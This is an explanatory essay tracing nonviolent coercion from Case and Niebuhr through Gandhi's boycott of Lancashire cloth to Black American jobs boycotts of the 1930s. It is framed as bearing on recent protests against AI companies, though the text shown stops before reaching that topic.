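# Nonviolent coercion from Niebuhr's Moral Man and Immoral Society to King's Letter from Birmingham Jail, and its bearing on protest against AI developers

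## How persuasion, coercion and violence differ

Nonviolent coercion means making an opponent act against its will by withholding something it needs, without intending to destroy life or property. Familiar forms include strikes, boycotts and refusing to pay taxes. In *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932), the American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr argued that persuasion does not make powerful groups give up their power, and he recommended nonviolent coercion to people too few or too weak to win by force. Martin Luther King Jr. cited him in the *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963), which defended the protests against racial segregation in that city. In 2025 and 2026, opponents of AI development marched, went on hunger strike, organised boycotts and signed staff petitions to make AI companies stop or slow down. Niebuhr's argument bears on what they can expect, provided we distinguish the acts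 that put pressure on a company from those that only appeal to it.

### Niebuhr and King

Niebuhr (1892–1971) grew up in the American Midwest, the son of a German immigrant pastor. After studying at Yale, he became pastor of Bethel Evangelical Church in Detroit in 1915. Its membership grew from 66 to nearly 700 by the time he left in 1928. The Gifford Archives' *Reinhold Niebuhr* credits him with "leading the struggle against Henry Ford's industrial policy", which may overstate his role. He attacked the assembly line and Ford's erratic employment practices, and he let union organisers speak from his pulpit, but the historian Ronald Stone thinks that he never talked to the assembly-line workers. A visit to Germany in 1923 strengthened his pacifism, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Niebuhr, Reinhold*. In 1928 he joined Union Theological Seminary in New York, where he taught until he retired.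 He ran for the state senate as a Socialist in 1930. He chaired the Fellowship of Reconciliation, a pacifist organisation, from 1931 to 1932, so he had only just stopped leading pacifists when he made his case for coercion. The King Institute's *Niebuhr, Reinhold*, an encyclopedia entry from the Stanford University institute that publishes King's papers, dates his break with the pacifist movement to 1933.

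King (1929–1968) was a Baptist minister from Atlanta who led some of the best-known campaigns against segregation in the American South, from the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955–56 to the voting-rights march from Selma to Montgomery in 1965. An assassin killed him three years later. He came across Niebuhr's work in 1949 as a student at Crozer Theological Seminary and wrote several papers on it during his doctorate at Boston University, including a 1953–54 essay titled *Reinhold Niebuhr*. According to the King Institute, King later invited Niebuhr to join the march from Selma, and Niebuhr telegraphed back that only a severe stroke prevented him from accepting.

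### What Niebuhr claimed about groups

Niebuhr wrote against educators and liberal Protestants who expected reason and good will to settle conflicts between classes, races and nations. He begins his introduction by arguing that a person can weigh other people's interests against his own and sometimes put theirs first, but that this is much harder for a group, if it is possible at all. King copied the central passage into a student essay, *Reinhold Niebuhr's Ethical Dualism*, which the King Institute publishes. In that passage, Niebuhr wrote that every human group has "less reason to guide and to check impulse, less capacity for self transcendence" than its members have in their personal dealings. Self-transcendence is the ability to step back from one's own position and see it as someone else would.

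Niebuhr used the term collective egoism for the self-interest of a group, which he thought was stronger than that of its members and less open to correction. He gave two causes. Groups hold together largely by impulse, and they rarely develop a collective reasoning strong enough to restrain it. Selfishness also accumulates, because people who would hesitate to press a selfish claim alone will press it in good conscience as a group.

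The owner of a small shop may decide to lose some money for the sake of his conscience, because the money is his. The manager of a chain may be just as decent, but if he does the same, he loses the shareholders' money and has to answer to them for it.

Niebuhr concluded from this that relations between groups are more political than ethical. How much power each side has will settle them at least as much as any judgement about what each side needs or deserves. This still allows argument some influence, and in the same introduction Niebuhr admitted that his title draws the contrast too sharply, though he thought it a fair indication of his thesis. He was right to admit this, because if groups are merely less moral than their members, by a margin that varies, then some groups will yield to argument on some questions. We can't predict from the general thesis which ones will, so anyone who applies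 it to a particular city or company has to look at how that body has responded to argument and to pressure.

### Four responses to a shop that turns people away

"Power" is a loose word that covers both a punch and a cancelled order. The title of Clarence Marsh Case's *Non-Violent Coercion* (1923), which Niebuhr cites, offers a more exact phrase, though Case knew that its two halves looked odd together and compared them to a lion and a lamb in one yoke. Case, who taught sociology at the State University of Iowa, had begun a dissertation shortly before the First World War on the psychology of passive resistance, the practice of Quakers, Mennonites and other sects whose members refused to fight. He came to think that the essence of their practice was the rejection of violent means, which led him to ask how much people could achieve without such means. He studied strikes, boycotts and the campaign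 that Mohandas Gandhi was then leading against British rule in India. He concluded that when these methods succeed, they do so through collective pressure, even when nobody uses violence.

Case distinguishes three methods of resisting or trying to change someone else's conduct: persuasion, nonviolent coercion and violence. A fourth possibility is not to resist at all. Suppose a shop in a small town refuses to serve Black customers.

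The people the shop turns away might practise nonresistance, which means refusing to use any pressure to resist evil. They may think the owner wicked and pray for him, but they shop in the next town and leave him alone. Case thought the word "nonresistance" contradicted itself and used it only for extremely submissive attitudes, because many sects that others called "nonresistant" had stubbornly resisted by disobeying orders and going to prison.

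Or they might try moral suasion, an appeal to reason or conscience alone. They write to the owner, visit him, perhaps ask his minister to speak to him. If this works, it does so by changing what he believes. Case's own term, persuasion, is slightly wider because it also includes arguments about expediency. A friend who tells the owner that he would earn more by serving everybody is still persuading him, as long as the friend has no control over whether the prediction comes true. If the friend adds that he will take his own business elsewhere until the policy changes, he is making a threat rather than a prediction.

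Case also recognised persuasion through suffering. If people ask to be served, are beaten for it and do not hit back, the owner may feel admiration, pity or remorse. These feelings can change his attitude, and so his actions, without any new argument.

Nonviolent coercion begins when people withhold something the shop needs. The customers it turns away have no business there to withdraw, so they need help from people the owner depends on, such as his white customers, his clerks or the drivers who deliver his stock. If enough of these people stay away, the owner must choose between serving everyone and losing money, and he dislikes both. In Case's own example, a union tells an employer to stop buying raw materials from non-union suppliers, and his workers walk out until he does. They have not used or threatened violence against him, nor have they persuaded him, because he still believes he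 was right whichever course he takes.

All such pressure is possible because even a very unequal arrangement needs some more or less voluntary cooperation from the people under it. In a strike, workers withdraw that cooperation from their employer, and in a boycott, buyers withdraw it from a seller. Gandhi's non-co-operation extended the same refusal to taxes, public offices and obedience to the law. The method is therefore unavailable to a group whose cooperation the opponent does not need, however just its complaint.

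Violence would be breaking the shop's windows, burning it down or beating its owner. Case defined violence as physical force used privately for personal ends, a definition meant to exclude the police. If the legislature bans discrimination and a court closes the shop for breaking that law, the owner has been coerced, and the coercion is backed by physical force. Case distinguished this public coercion from what he also called "social" coercion, which people bring about simply by changing their ordinary dealings with one another.

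### Acts that persuade and coerce at once

Protests usually combine methods. Suppose twenty people picket a shop with placards that explain what is wrong with its policy. The owner reads the placards, and so far the picket is only an argument. His customers read them too, and some agree and shop elsewhere. Others have no opinion but stay away because they dislike walking past a picket, and by the end of the week the owner has lost a fifth of his trade. The picket has persuaded some customers, put off others and coerced the owner, so whether it counts as persuasion or coercion depends on whose conduct is in question.

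Edward Alsworth Ross, the sociologist who had suggested the subject to Case, thought this indirect route was the usual one. In his introduction to Case's book, he wrote that nonviolent disobedience wins, if it wins, less by touching the conscience of the masters than by gaining the sympathy of onlookers. Case similarly thought that the public can usually decide which side loses more in a strike or boycott, because the method fails without the public's voluntary help. On this view, a movement combines moral suasion, aimed at bystanders, with coercion, aimed at the opponent.

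The hunger strike is harder to classify. Case called it persuasion through suffering but added that it is partly coercive, because the striker deliberately starves himself to present the other side with a dilemma it could end by consenting. Yet someone who fasts outside a shop withholds nothing the owner needs. If the owner gives in out of pity, he has been persuaded. If he gives in because he fears that a death on his doorstep would ruin his trade, he has been coerced, much as he would be by a boycott. If he feels no pity and expects no loss, he can wait. So the fast coerces only when other people are ready to punish the owner for letting the striker starve.

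Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether an owner facing a boycott was persuaded or coerced. If he gave in, he has good reason to claim a change of heart rather than admit defeat. His later conduct is better evidence. An owner who really changed his mind will keep serving everyone after the pickets have gone home, whereas one who only wanted his customers back may return to his old policy as soon as it is safe. Even this test can mislead, since a man may get used to a practice he adopted under pressure, or a new law may forbid him to go back. Case valued law because, he observed, it stays in force by its own momentum after the strong feeling that led to its passage has ebbed. He expected the "masses of disinherited men" to turn to the state in the end, and he thought strikes and boycotts were useful in the meantime.

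Case called violence incurably evil and persuasion at worst harmless, but he thought the worth of nonviolent coercion depends on its purpose and the spirit in which people use it. That seems right, since after a boycott makes a shop serve everyone, white customers who preferred the old policy can boycott it in turn. Case saw one safeguard, which is that the method also hurts those who use it. Strikers lose wages and boycotters walk further for their groceries, so they have a reason not to start lightly that a man with a gun lacks. This safeguard is weaker than he supposed, because a rich group can bear such losses for much longer than a poor one.

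Case worried more about the strain of sustaining a nonviolent campaign than about its morality. He wrote that in practice such campaigns almost always fail, because people either lose heart and drift away or lose patience and turn violent. He thought defeat became more likely the longer a struggle lasted, so victories "must be swift". He was writing just after Gandhi had called off mass civil disobedience because of rioting and gone to prison, which may have coloured his judgement. The Black residents of Montgomery later stayed off the city's buses for more than a year without giving up or turning violent.

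## Niebuhr's argument of 1932 and Gandhi's boycott of English cloth

When Case published his book in 1923, Gandhi was in prison and his first national campaign in India had broken down. By 1932 Gandhi had led a second, British ministers had met with him in London, and many people in the cotton towns of Lancashire blamed him for their unemployment. His boycott of English cloth gave Niebuhr an example of what nonviolent coercion can do and whom it hurts.

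### Why Niebuhr did not trust argument alone

Niebuhr opened *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932) by attacking American social scientists who thought that injustice came mainly from ignorance. The philosopher John Dewey hoped that people would build a social science by experiment, as they had built physics, and use it to run society better. Niebuhr answered that physicists had only had to overcome traditions that rested on ignorance. The traditions that hold back social reform, he argued, rest on the economic interest of the people who gain from them, so a landlord may keep charging rents that he knows harm his tenants.

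Other scholars recommended that the two sides of a conflict confer and moderate their demands. Niebuhr agreed that countless conflicts should end that way, but he doubted the value of talks between very unequal parties. Factory owners, for example, have so much power that they can win a debate with their workers however poor their reasons are. He asked how much England would have granted India at the Round Table Conference, the London talks on India's constitution, if non-co-operation had not forced the issue. Even Case, whose analysis Niebuhr called excellent, had hoped in a later book that industrial leaders could come to see despotic management as an anachronism in a democracy. Niebuhr replied that discovering they are out of date does not make despots abdicate.

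He concluded that "power must be challenged by power". Reason and conscience may soften the struggle, on his view, but they cannot replace it.

### The argument in four steps

Niebuhr makes the case for coercion mainly in two chapters of the book, chapter 5 on the ethics of privileged classes and chapter 9 on how to preserve moral values in politics.

1. Privileged groups mistake their own interest for public order. A man can hardly defend a large inequality by saying that he enjoys it, so he looks for proof that it benefits everyone. He may say that his privileges reward superior ability, although people like him have denied others the schooling that would have let them develop the same ability. He also comes to think of the arrangement that favours him as order itself, and of anyone who attacks it as an enemy of order. Niebuhr thought that much of this was sincere.

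2. The existing peace already contains hidden coercion. An employer who can dismiss a worker has no need to hit him. Economic power, propaganda and the routine business of government keep people in their places, with the police in reserve. Those who do not suffer from this pressure seldom notice it, so they blame whoever first disturbs the peace. Niebuhr observed that newspapers would express horror at the violence of strikers and then call for the militia.

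3. Equal justice ranks above peace. Every peace so far has frozen some inequality of power into place, which makes it more like an armistice. Niebuhr took equal justice to be the most rational aim for a society, though he doubted that any society would fully reach it. It follows that Indians had a better moral right to challenge British rule than Britain had to maintain it by force.

4. We should therefore judge coercion by its end first and by its method second. A struggle for greater equality has a justification that a struggle to keep privileges lacks. Whether the people who wage it should use violence is a separate question, and Niebuhr thought that the answer depended on the likely consequences.

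A pacifist can accept everything here about privilege and hidden pressure and still refuse to rank equality above peace. She may think it worse to kill a man than to underpay him, however unjust the wage. Niebuhr had no proof that she is wrong, but he could say that the underpaid man suffers more from her preference for peace than she does.

Niebuhr's psychology is also in some tension with his conclusion that we should judge a struggle by its end, because he expects the people in it to exaggerate how good that end is. If groups deceive themselves about their own interests, rebels may be as sure as rulers that they are serving justice. Niebuhr even wrote that workers must believe in the justice and probable triumph of their cause more firmly than an impartial science would allow, because morale depends on dogmas, symbols and "emotionally potent oversimplifications".

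### Intended harm and inevitable harm

Niebuhr accepted that violence is coercion intended to destroy life or property, but he warned against confusing intent with result, because nonviolent coercion also destroys things. A strike can ruin goods and machinery, and a long boycott can take away a town's livelihood. The organisers do not intend this destruction, but they cannot avoid it. Niebuhr also contrasted the aggressive character of violence with the negative character of non-co-operation. He found that neither contrast drew an absolute line between violent and nonviolent coercion, and he thought that anyone who accepts coercion at all has to weigh both kinds by their effects.

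As an example, Niebuhr wrote that Gandhi's boycott impoverished the cotton spinners of Lancashire, though they could hardly be held responsible for British imperialism. Pressure on a group cannot spare its innocent members, because they depend on its policies whether or not they had any say in them. Elsewhere in the book he compared the hungry children of the cotton districts to the German children who died because of the Allied blockade in the First World War.

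Niebuhr added that non-co-operation coerces and destroys more surely as a society becomes more intricate and interdependent. A family that grows its own food and weaves its own cloth can ignore a boycott, but a spinner in Lancashire bought his bread with wages that came from customers thousands of miles away. Such dependence lets boycotters put pressure on an opponent they could never reach by force, but it also spreads the harm to people with whom they have no quarrel.

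Niebuhr did not distinguish carefully enough between intended and inevitable harm. A boycott works only if somebody loses money, so the organisers intend the loss of trade, but they do not need anyone to go hungry. If the British government had paid every idle spinner a full wage, mill owners would still have lost orders and the Treasury would still have lost money. An assassin, by contrast, fails if his victim survives. But in a town with one industry, hunger follows so predictably from lost orders that the organisers are still responsible for it.

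### How much the boycott hurt Lancashire

Gandhi developed his methods in South Africa, where he led Indian immigrants against discriminatory laws, before he returned to India in 1915. During the 1920s he travelled the country to promote khadi, cloth that Indians spun and wove by hand. According to Akhtar's *A Visitor in Lancashire*, the movement was meant to bring extra income to villages that lived almost wholly by farming, and to use Indians' power as consumers against the economic core of the imperial system. Before the First World War, India had bought about 60 per cent of Lancashire's cotton products, some three billion yards of cloth in 1913.

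The Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, called for a boycott of British cotton in 1929. The following spring Gandhi walked to the sea to make salt in defiance of the law, and millions of people joined rent strikes, refused to pay taxes and stopped buying British goods. In March 1931 Gandhi made a truce with the Viceroy, Lord Irwin, and that September he went to London for the second Round Table Conference. Akhtar credits the boycott with winning him a seat at the conference.

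Many people in Lancashire were sure that the boycott had caused their troubles, but officials were less certain. In April 1931, 8,000 people at a meeting in Blackburn heard that Indians had cultivated hostility to Britain "beyond all economic reason". In June 1930 the President of the Board of Trade had told the Commons that the boycott had certainly harmed the cotton trade, but that he could not separate its effect from other factors (Hansard, 1930). The Secretary of State for India later said that Indians were boycotting cotton much more severely than other goods and that the boycott was weakening over India as a whole (Hansard, *British goods boycott*). The government's Senior Trade Commissioner in India noted in a despatch that India was already sliding into the world depression when the boycott began (Hansard, 1931).

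Lancashire's trouble had started well before that. After the war, firms in Japan, the United States and India itself merged and bought new machinery that Lancashire's mills could not afford. *When Mahatma Gandhi was welcomed by textile mill workers of Lancashire* treats the boycott as less important than foreign competition and the industry's lack of innovation, and suggests that it took most of the blame because it was so visible. The Indian tariffs of the period also explain less than they seem to. In *Deliberate Surrender?*, Arthi, Lampe and colleagues (2023) studied 114 categories of goods from 42 countries and found that Indian trade policy between the wars reduced total imports but substantially raised imports from Britain. That result covers all goods together, so cotton cloth may have fared worse.

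Niebuhr probably overstated the boycott's effect when he wrote that it impoverished the spinners, since it deepened a slump that had other causes. Gandhi was therefore less responsible for the suffering in the cotton towns, but the boycott also put less pressure on Britain than that suffering suggested. The conference ended in December 1931 without an agreement on self-government, and by early January the government had put Gandhi back in prison. Non-co-operation had made Britain negotiate with him, as Niebuhr implied in his question about the conference, without getting him what he wanted.

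### The quarrel over "soul-force"

Gandhi called his method satyagraha, usually translated as "truth-force" or "soul-force", and contrasted it with the force of the body. Niebuhr thought that this confused a boycott with an appeal to conscience. A refusal to buy cloth physically restrains what other people can do, whether the boycotter feels love or hatred. On his reading, Gandhi had begun by hoping that purely moral forces could overcome injustice, then found that petitions and deputations did not move the Government of India. He turned to strikes and boycotts but kept describing them in words that suited nonresistance. Niebuhr called this a pardonable confusion in someone trying to be both a saint and a statesman.

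Some of Gandhi's own statements support the charge. *Gandhi on the Theory of Voluntary Servitude* quotes him as saying, "No Government can subsist if the people cease to serve it." He added that a government would come to a standstill if people suddenly withdrew their co-operation in every detail. This would happen even if no official repented. It would depend on how many people refused to co-operate and how much they would sacrifice, which Gandhi said remained to be seen.

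Not all of Gandhi's followers shared his view. The Indian writer Krishnalal Shridharani, whose *War Without Violence* (1939) served some American pacifists as a textbook, admitted that satyagraha contained an element of coercion, despite what Gandhi said. He preferred the word "compulsion" because "coercion" suggested revenge or punishment to some people. Paullin's *Introduction to Non-violence*, a study of pacifist methods written during the Second World War, similarly counted strikes, boycotts and mass demonstrations as partly coercive. Paullin also thought it valid to distinguish between outwardly similar acts by the spirit in which people do them.

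Niebuhr could agree with that last point, since he cared a good deal about the spirit of a campaign. He denied only that a good spirit stops a boycott from being pressure. He seems to have been right, because a weaver who loses his job to a boycott is just as poor whether the boycotters acted from love or from spite.

### What he still granted to nonviolence

After playing down the difference between violent and nonviolent coercion, Niebuhr argued that it mattered a great deal in practice. Violence breeds resentment on both sides, and each becomes too obsessed with the other's crimes to notice its own. Nonviolent resisters can avoid some of this by enduring more suffering than they cause. At his trial in 1922, Gandhi told the judge that he would submit cheerfully to the highest penalty, which made it hard to believe that he was acting out of malice.

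A campaign without hatred can also attack a system without insulting everyone who works in it. Niebuhr contrasted Gandhi with the American abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison, whose attacks on slave owners, Niebuhr thought, had united the South in defence of slavery. Many slave owners were decent men by the standards they had inherited, and they took the attacks as proof that Garrison was perverse. Gandhi harshly condemned British rule but assured individual Englishmen that he did not think they were bad.

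Niebuhr gave most weight to nonviolence's effect on neutral people. A privileged group presents itself as the guardian of order, and rebels who burn buildings support that claim. If they instead sit down and wait for the police, the authorities will still call them traitors but will have more trouble convincing people who have not taken sides. Niebuhr thought Gandhi's talks with Irwin would have been unthinkable in a violent struggle.

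Niebuhr's evidence for the softening of resentment was that the Lancashire cotton workers received Gandhi kindly in September 1931. They did, although more than 10,000 people were out of work in Darwen alone, and the police had searched the town for places where a gunman might hide. A crowd of three or four thousand waited for him at Darwen station, but he had got off at the previous stop. At one mill two women took him by the arms and led three cheers for "Mr Gandeye". The British Movietone Gazette newsreel *Gandhi in Lancashire Sees for Himself* (1931) shows men and women cheering him. John Lee, an official who met him, said that if he were an Indian he would be a disciple of Gandhi.

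But the workers had other reasons to be friendly. The BBC's *When Gandhi met Darwen's mill workers* explains that the mill-owning Davies family had invited Gandhi to see the hardship for himself, and many people hoped he would then call off the boycott. One woman, who was seven at the time, remembered her mother telling her that an important man from India was going to make things better with the cotton trade. Irina Spector-Marks's *Mr. Gandhi Visits Lancashire* shows that both sides had promised friendly discussion, but the mill towns wanted to talk about their poverty, while Gandhi wanted to win British voters over to Indian independence.

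He also came during a truce. In a speech at Springvale, which My Science School quotes, he said that since March Indians had not singled out British cloth from other foreign cloth for boycott. His only concession was an offer to prefer Lancashire's cloth to other imports if Britain and India reached an honourable settlement. He said that his share in the unemployment distressed him but was "wholly unintended", and that Lancashire's poverty was slight compared with that of India's starving millions. When some old weavers told him how bad things were, he replied that they had no idea what poverty was. A trade unionist called the outcome "enlightenment without hope".

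The visit supports Niebuhr's claim that a nonviolent campaign leaves less hatred behind, since nobody attacked Gandhi even though thousands of people blamed him for their poverty. It is poor evidence that the campaign persuaded them, because they liked Gandhi but still thought the boycott was unfair. A month later, a general election fought mainly over the economic crisis returned a Parliament dominated by Conservatives, a result that a campaigner for Indian independence is unlikely to have wanted.

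### Replies from Gandhi's side

Gandhi agreed with Niebuhr that reason alone seldom moves people who have something to lose. He held that suffering has to come first, because an opponent who sees people accept pain for their cause without hitting back may begin to listen to arguments he had shut out. *Gandhi wields the weapon of moral power* presents the method as a series of steps for converting an opponent, which Gandhi extended from private life to politics and industry. Case called this persuasion through suffering, and Niebuhr's argument does not rule it out. The question is how often such persuasion, rather than the loss of trade or revenue, decides the result.

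Richard Gregg, an American lawyer who had lived with Gandhi in India, tried to explain the psychology of nonviolent resistance in *The Power of Non-Violence* (1934), calling it moral jiu-jitsu. An attacker expects his victim to fight or run away. If the victim does neither, the attacker loses his moral balance, much as a wrestler stumbles when the man he is pushing gives way. He starts to worry about how he looks to onlookers, then to doubt himself. Gregg insisted that the resister's aim was to convert his opponent and reach a settlement that satisfied them both.

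This is plausible for a policeman who can see the face of the person he is clubbing, but a Manchester merchant who reads that his orders have fallen has no such experience. Gregg's opening case fits Niebuhr's account better than Gregg's. In the mid-nineteenth century, when the Austrian government was trying to subordinate Hungary, Francis Deák organised a national campaign of non-co-operation in which Hungarians boycotted Austrian goods and refused to recognise the government. The emperor restored Hungary's constitution in 1867, but Prussia had defeated his army the year before, and he needed the Hungarians.

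In 1924 and 1925, volunteers at Vykom in southern India stood day after day at police barricades on the roads around a temple to protest high-caste Hindus' refusal to let "untouchables" use those roads. The campaign ended in a compromise that opened most of the roads. Gregg and others reported that the volunteers' patience had won over the Brahmins, which would make Vykom a better case of conversion. But Mary Elizabeth King re-examined the campaign in *Gandhian Nonviolent Struggle and Untouchability in South India* (2015) and concluded that the Brahmins had no such change of heart.

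The political scientist Joan Bondurant conceded more in *Conquest of Violence* (1958). She accepted that satyagraha contains a real element of coercion, and that boycotts and strikes may make an opponent do what he did not at first want to do. She argued that satyagraha was distinctive in how people applied the pressure. They had to keep talking to the opponent, treat their own demand as open to correction and look for a settlement that neither side had started with. She did not count stubborn pressure for a fixed demand as satyagraha, even when it was nonviolent.

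Her account is more honest than the talk of soul-force, but it sets a standard that a mass boycott will rarely meet. Gandhi listened patiently in Lancashire and went home with the same policy. Millions of Indians had made sacrifices for the boycott, and he could hardly break his promises to them after a weekend of conversation in England.

Karuna Mantena went further in *Another Realism* (2012) and denied that Gandhi was an idealist at all. She argued that he expected political conflict to escalate and entrench both sides, and that he designed satyagraha as a self-limiting form of action. Niebuhr valued nonviolence for much the same reasons, but he thought that a group might reasonably choose violence if it could win quickly. On Mantena's reading, Gandhi did not believe that anyone could control the effects of violence well enough to make that choice. *Competing Theories of Nonviolent Politics*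 (2023) adds that critics have turned principled nonviolence into a straw man, a naive faith in harmony that objects to all coercion. Niebuhr was only partly guilty of this, since he called Gandhi confused but also too realistic ever to commit himself to pure nonresistance.

According to Danielson (2009), American pacifists had admired Gandhi since the First World War but feared that boycotts and civil disobedience lacked the spirit of love. They began to reassess Gandhi's methods in the 1930s, after Niebuhr and others had accused them of being helpless against injustice, an effect Niebuhr may not have expected. By the early 1940s, Paullin reports, the Fellowship of Reconciliation, which Niebuhr had once chaired, had a committee to apply those methods to racial discrimination and other conflicts in the United States.

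### Whether the end justifies the means

If a just end can justify coercion, and no absolute line separates nonviolent coercion from violence, it seems that a just end can justify violence too. Niebuhr accepted this. He wrote that a revolution could not be ruled out on purely ethical grounds if a short period of violence could establish a just society and preserve it. He compared permissible violence to surgery, in which the wound has to heal quickly. He doubted that revolutionaries would often meet this condition, but his doubts were about results rather than principle.

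Pacifists have objected in two ways, which Paullin distinguishes. Aldous Huxley argued in *Ends and Means* (1937) that nobody can reach a good goal by means inconsistent with it. Paullin points out that this is a claim about what works, so a violent revolution that led to lasting justice would count against it. Absolute pacifists instead hold that injury to any human being is the greatest evil, and they would refuse to inflict it even if it worked.

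Niebuhr could answer Huxley by examining cases, and he half agreed with him, since his account of resentment implies that violent methods tend to spoil their results. Against the absolute pacifist he could only repeat that peace is not the highest good. His own theory contains a better objection to his position than either of theirs. To apply his test, a group has to estimate whether its cause serves equality and whether its violence will be brief, but he had argued that groups are bad judges in their own case. A movement that distrusts its own judgement therefore has good reason to rule out violence in advance, even if it can imagine cases where violence would be right. Niebuhr preferred to decide case by case, which is hard for people whose morale, as he said, depends on oversimplification.

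### An opponent with some conscience

Niebuhr later cut his remaining ties to pacifism. He left the Fellowship of Reconciliation after its members split over whether they could support workers who used force, and as Hitler's power grew, he turned against pacifists in the democracies. In *Why the Christian Church Is Not Pacifist* (1940), he argued that Jesus had taught nonresistance, and that Christians who cited him in support of nonviolent resistance were reading a political method into the Gospels. He respected pacifists who withdrew from politics and admitted that they had no policy for dealing with tyrants, but had no patience with those who offered nonresistance as one.

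Niebuhr also came to stress that nonviolent resistance needs an opponent with some conscience. Britain had elections, churches and a fairly free press, and when Gandhi visited the cotton towns, the police were there to protect him. He could have done very little against a government willing to shoot him and suppress the news.

A government's conscience affects how it responds to a boycott or strike. When Indians stop buying English cloth, sales fall whether or not the British have a conscience, and even a ruthless government is open to pressure from people who withhold labour or taxes it needs. If it is ready to kill enough of them, however, most of the others will go back to work. The British in India jailed tens of thousands of people in 1930, and their police beat unarmed marchers at the Dharasana salt works. But they did not kill Gandhi, and within a year the Viceroy was negotiating with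 him.

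## Niebuhr's forecast for Black Americans and his later caution

Niebuhr turned to his own country in the last pages of chapter 9. He wrote that nonviolence is especially useful to an oppressed group that is "hopelessly in the minority" and can't build up enough power to match its oppressors. Indians vastly outnumbered the British in India, but Black Americans made up only about a tenth of the US population. Niebuhr thought their emancipation probably depended on developing this kind of strategy.

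### The forecast of 1932

Niebuhr credited white philanthropists with paying for schools that trained many Black leaders, and interracial commissions with clearing up misunderstandings. But the commissions asked only for what white people would grant without much annoyance, such as better sanitation, police protection and schools. They did not challenge the laws and customs that kept Black people from voting, or address Black poverty. However many individuals took up the cause, Niebuhr wrote, "the white race in America will not admit the Negro to equal rights" unless someone forced it to. He thought all history justified being dogmatic on this point.

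Niebuhr expected an armed revolt by Black Americans to end in catastrophe, because white people were far more numerous and violence would inflame their prejudices. He thought nonviolence would reduce this danger but not remove it. He suggested boycotting banks that discriminated in lending, stores that served Black customers but would not employ Black workers, and public service corporations that discriminated. He also suggested refusing to pay taxes to states that spent far less on Black children's schooling than on white children's. He expected the boycotts to have only "some measure of success", and thought that tax refusal might work equally well. His view of tax refusal seems optimistic, because a state can seize the property of people who do not pay, whereas no law makes anyone shop at a particular store.

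Niebuhr added that Black Americans had "peculiar spiritual gifts" for such a campaign. He meant this as praise, but it fits badly with the rest of his argument. He attributed their patience to race, when people might well learn such patience from living among neighbours who could kill them with impunity.

*Reinhold Niebuhr, Eric Garner and white privilege* (Gushee, 2014) credits Niebuhr with anticipating the civil disobedience of the civil rights movement. That is fair, but he wrote that one "waits for such a campaign", although part of what he recommended was already happening: Black Chicagoans had been boycotting stores since 1929.

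### Boycotts of stores that would not hire

The Chicago Whip, a Black-owned newspaper, ran the Chicago campaign. *The Boycott*, by the Black scholar and editor W.E.B. Du Bois (1930), described how it worked. The paper surveyed businesses on the South Side that depended on Black customers and estimated that they could employ 7,000 Black workers. An investigator counted the white and Black customers at each business to determine how much of its trade was Black. Someone from the paper then raised this with the owner, and the Whip published his reply. Both sides could therefore estimate what a boycott would cost before it began.

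After five months, more than 400 people had found jobs through the Whip's office and about 600 more had found them indirectly. The paper had hoped for 5,000 by the spring of 1930. Mullen, in *Don't Buy Where You Can't Work Movement*, puts the final number at more than 2,000, mostly clerks in department stores. Gavins (2016), in *Jobs Campaigns*, reports similar protests in 36 cities between 1929 and 1941, eleven of them in the South.

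The Washington campaign began at a hamburger restaurant in August 1933, as Pacifico recounts in *Don't Buy Where You Can't Work*. The restaurant depended entirely on Black customers, but its white owners fired three Black workers and replaced them with white workers. John Aubrey Davis, a 21-year-old recent college graduate, organised young men from the neighbourhood to picket. The restaurant closed the next day, and the owners rehired the three workers the day after that.

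Davis and his friends then founded the New Negro Alliance, which picketed a store only after negotiations had failed. Its next large target was the A&P grocery chain, which had opened a store with an all-white staff in a Black neighbourhood. The Alliance began picketing that store in late September and two more A&P stores in October. By December the chain had hired 18 Black clerks, including a manager.

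The same method failed against Peoples Drug Stores. The Alliance picketed two of its shops for 16 months, and their sales dropped sharply because few Black customers went in. But the company had 40 shops in the area, so it could bear the loss and kept refusing to promote Black staff. A three-month campaign against the Safeway grocery chain in 1941 also failed. A&P was a large chain too, so size alone can't explain these refusals. A&P had already given way to a boycott in Columbus, Ohio, and may have seen sooner that hiring a few clerks was cheaper than a long dispute.

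Picketers spent eight weeks outside Blumstein's department store in Harlem in the summer of 1934. The store agreed to hire 35 Black staff, according to Robertson's *"Don't Buy Where You Can't Work" campaigns in Harlem*, or 45, according to another study of the boycott, *Don't Buy Where You Can't Work*. The campaigners then quarreled. The women Blumstein's hired were all light-skinned, and none had picketed. A breakaway group picketed other stores, demanding jobs for its own members.

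These boycotts were not always peaceful. Robertson describes someone taking a porcelain jar from a man who had bought it at Blumstein's and smashing it on the pavement. A columnist who supported the boycott of Blumstein's complained that other pickets were bothering tiny shops where a man and his wife could barely make a living. Many shopkeepers in Harlem were Jewish, and Greenberg, in *Political Consumer Action*, writes that anti-Semitism proved "a compelling tactic in many ways". Niebuhr had hoped that nonviolent pressure would cause less resentment than violence. It probably did, but in Harlem a quarrel over jobs could easily turn into hatred of the shop owners.

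### The law on picketing

In October 1934, a New York judge barred the breakaway group from picketing one store. He ruled that the dispute was about race rather than labour, so the law protecting pickets in labour disputes did not apply. Judges in Washington issued similar orders against the Alliance, and most of its picketing stopped until it won its Supreme Court case in March 1938.

That case, *New Negro Alliance v. Sanitary Grocery Co* (1938), concerned one man who had picketed a store with a placard for one day. A lower court had forbidden the Alliance to picket the company's stores or urge people to boycott them. The justices ruled six to two that a protest against racial discrimination in hiring was a labour dispute, so federal judges could not forbid peaceful picketing. Justice Roberts wrote that such discrimination might be thought "more unfair and less excusable" than discrimination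 against union members.

The Court found that the man had coerced no customers, and it treated his placard as peaceful persuasion. The ruling therefore let protesters coerce the company by persuading its customers. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry *New Negro Alliance v. Sanitary Grocery Co., Inc*, the ruling later helped the boycotts in Montgomery and Birmingham.

### What the boycotts won

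Pacifico cites an estimate that the Alliance had secured 5,106 jobs by 1940, though she warns that nobody can calculate the number precisely. She also cites a study that credits the campaigns nationwide with 75,000 new jobs. About two million Black Americans were out of work in 1933, so even 75,000 jobs would have employed less than 4 percent of them.

The Alliance never tried to secure equal wages for the people it helped. Most stores hired only a few Black workers, and most Black Washingtonians worked outside their own neighbourhoods, for employers who did not depend on Black customers. In Case's terms, the only cooperation they could withdraw from those employers was their labour, which was easy to replace during the Depression.

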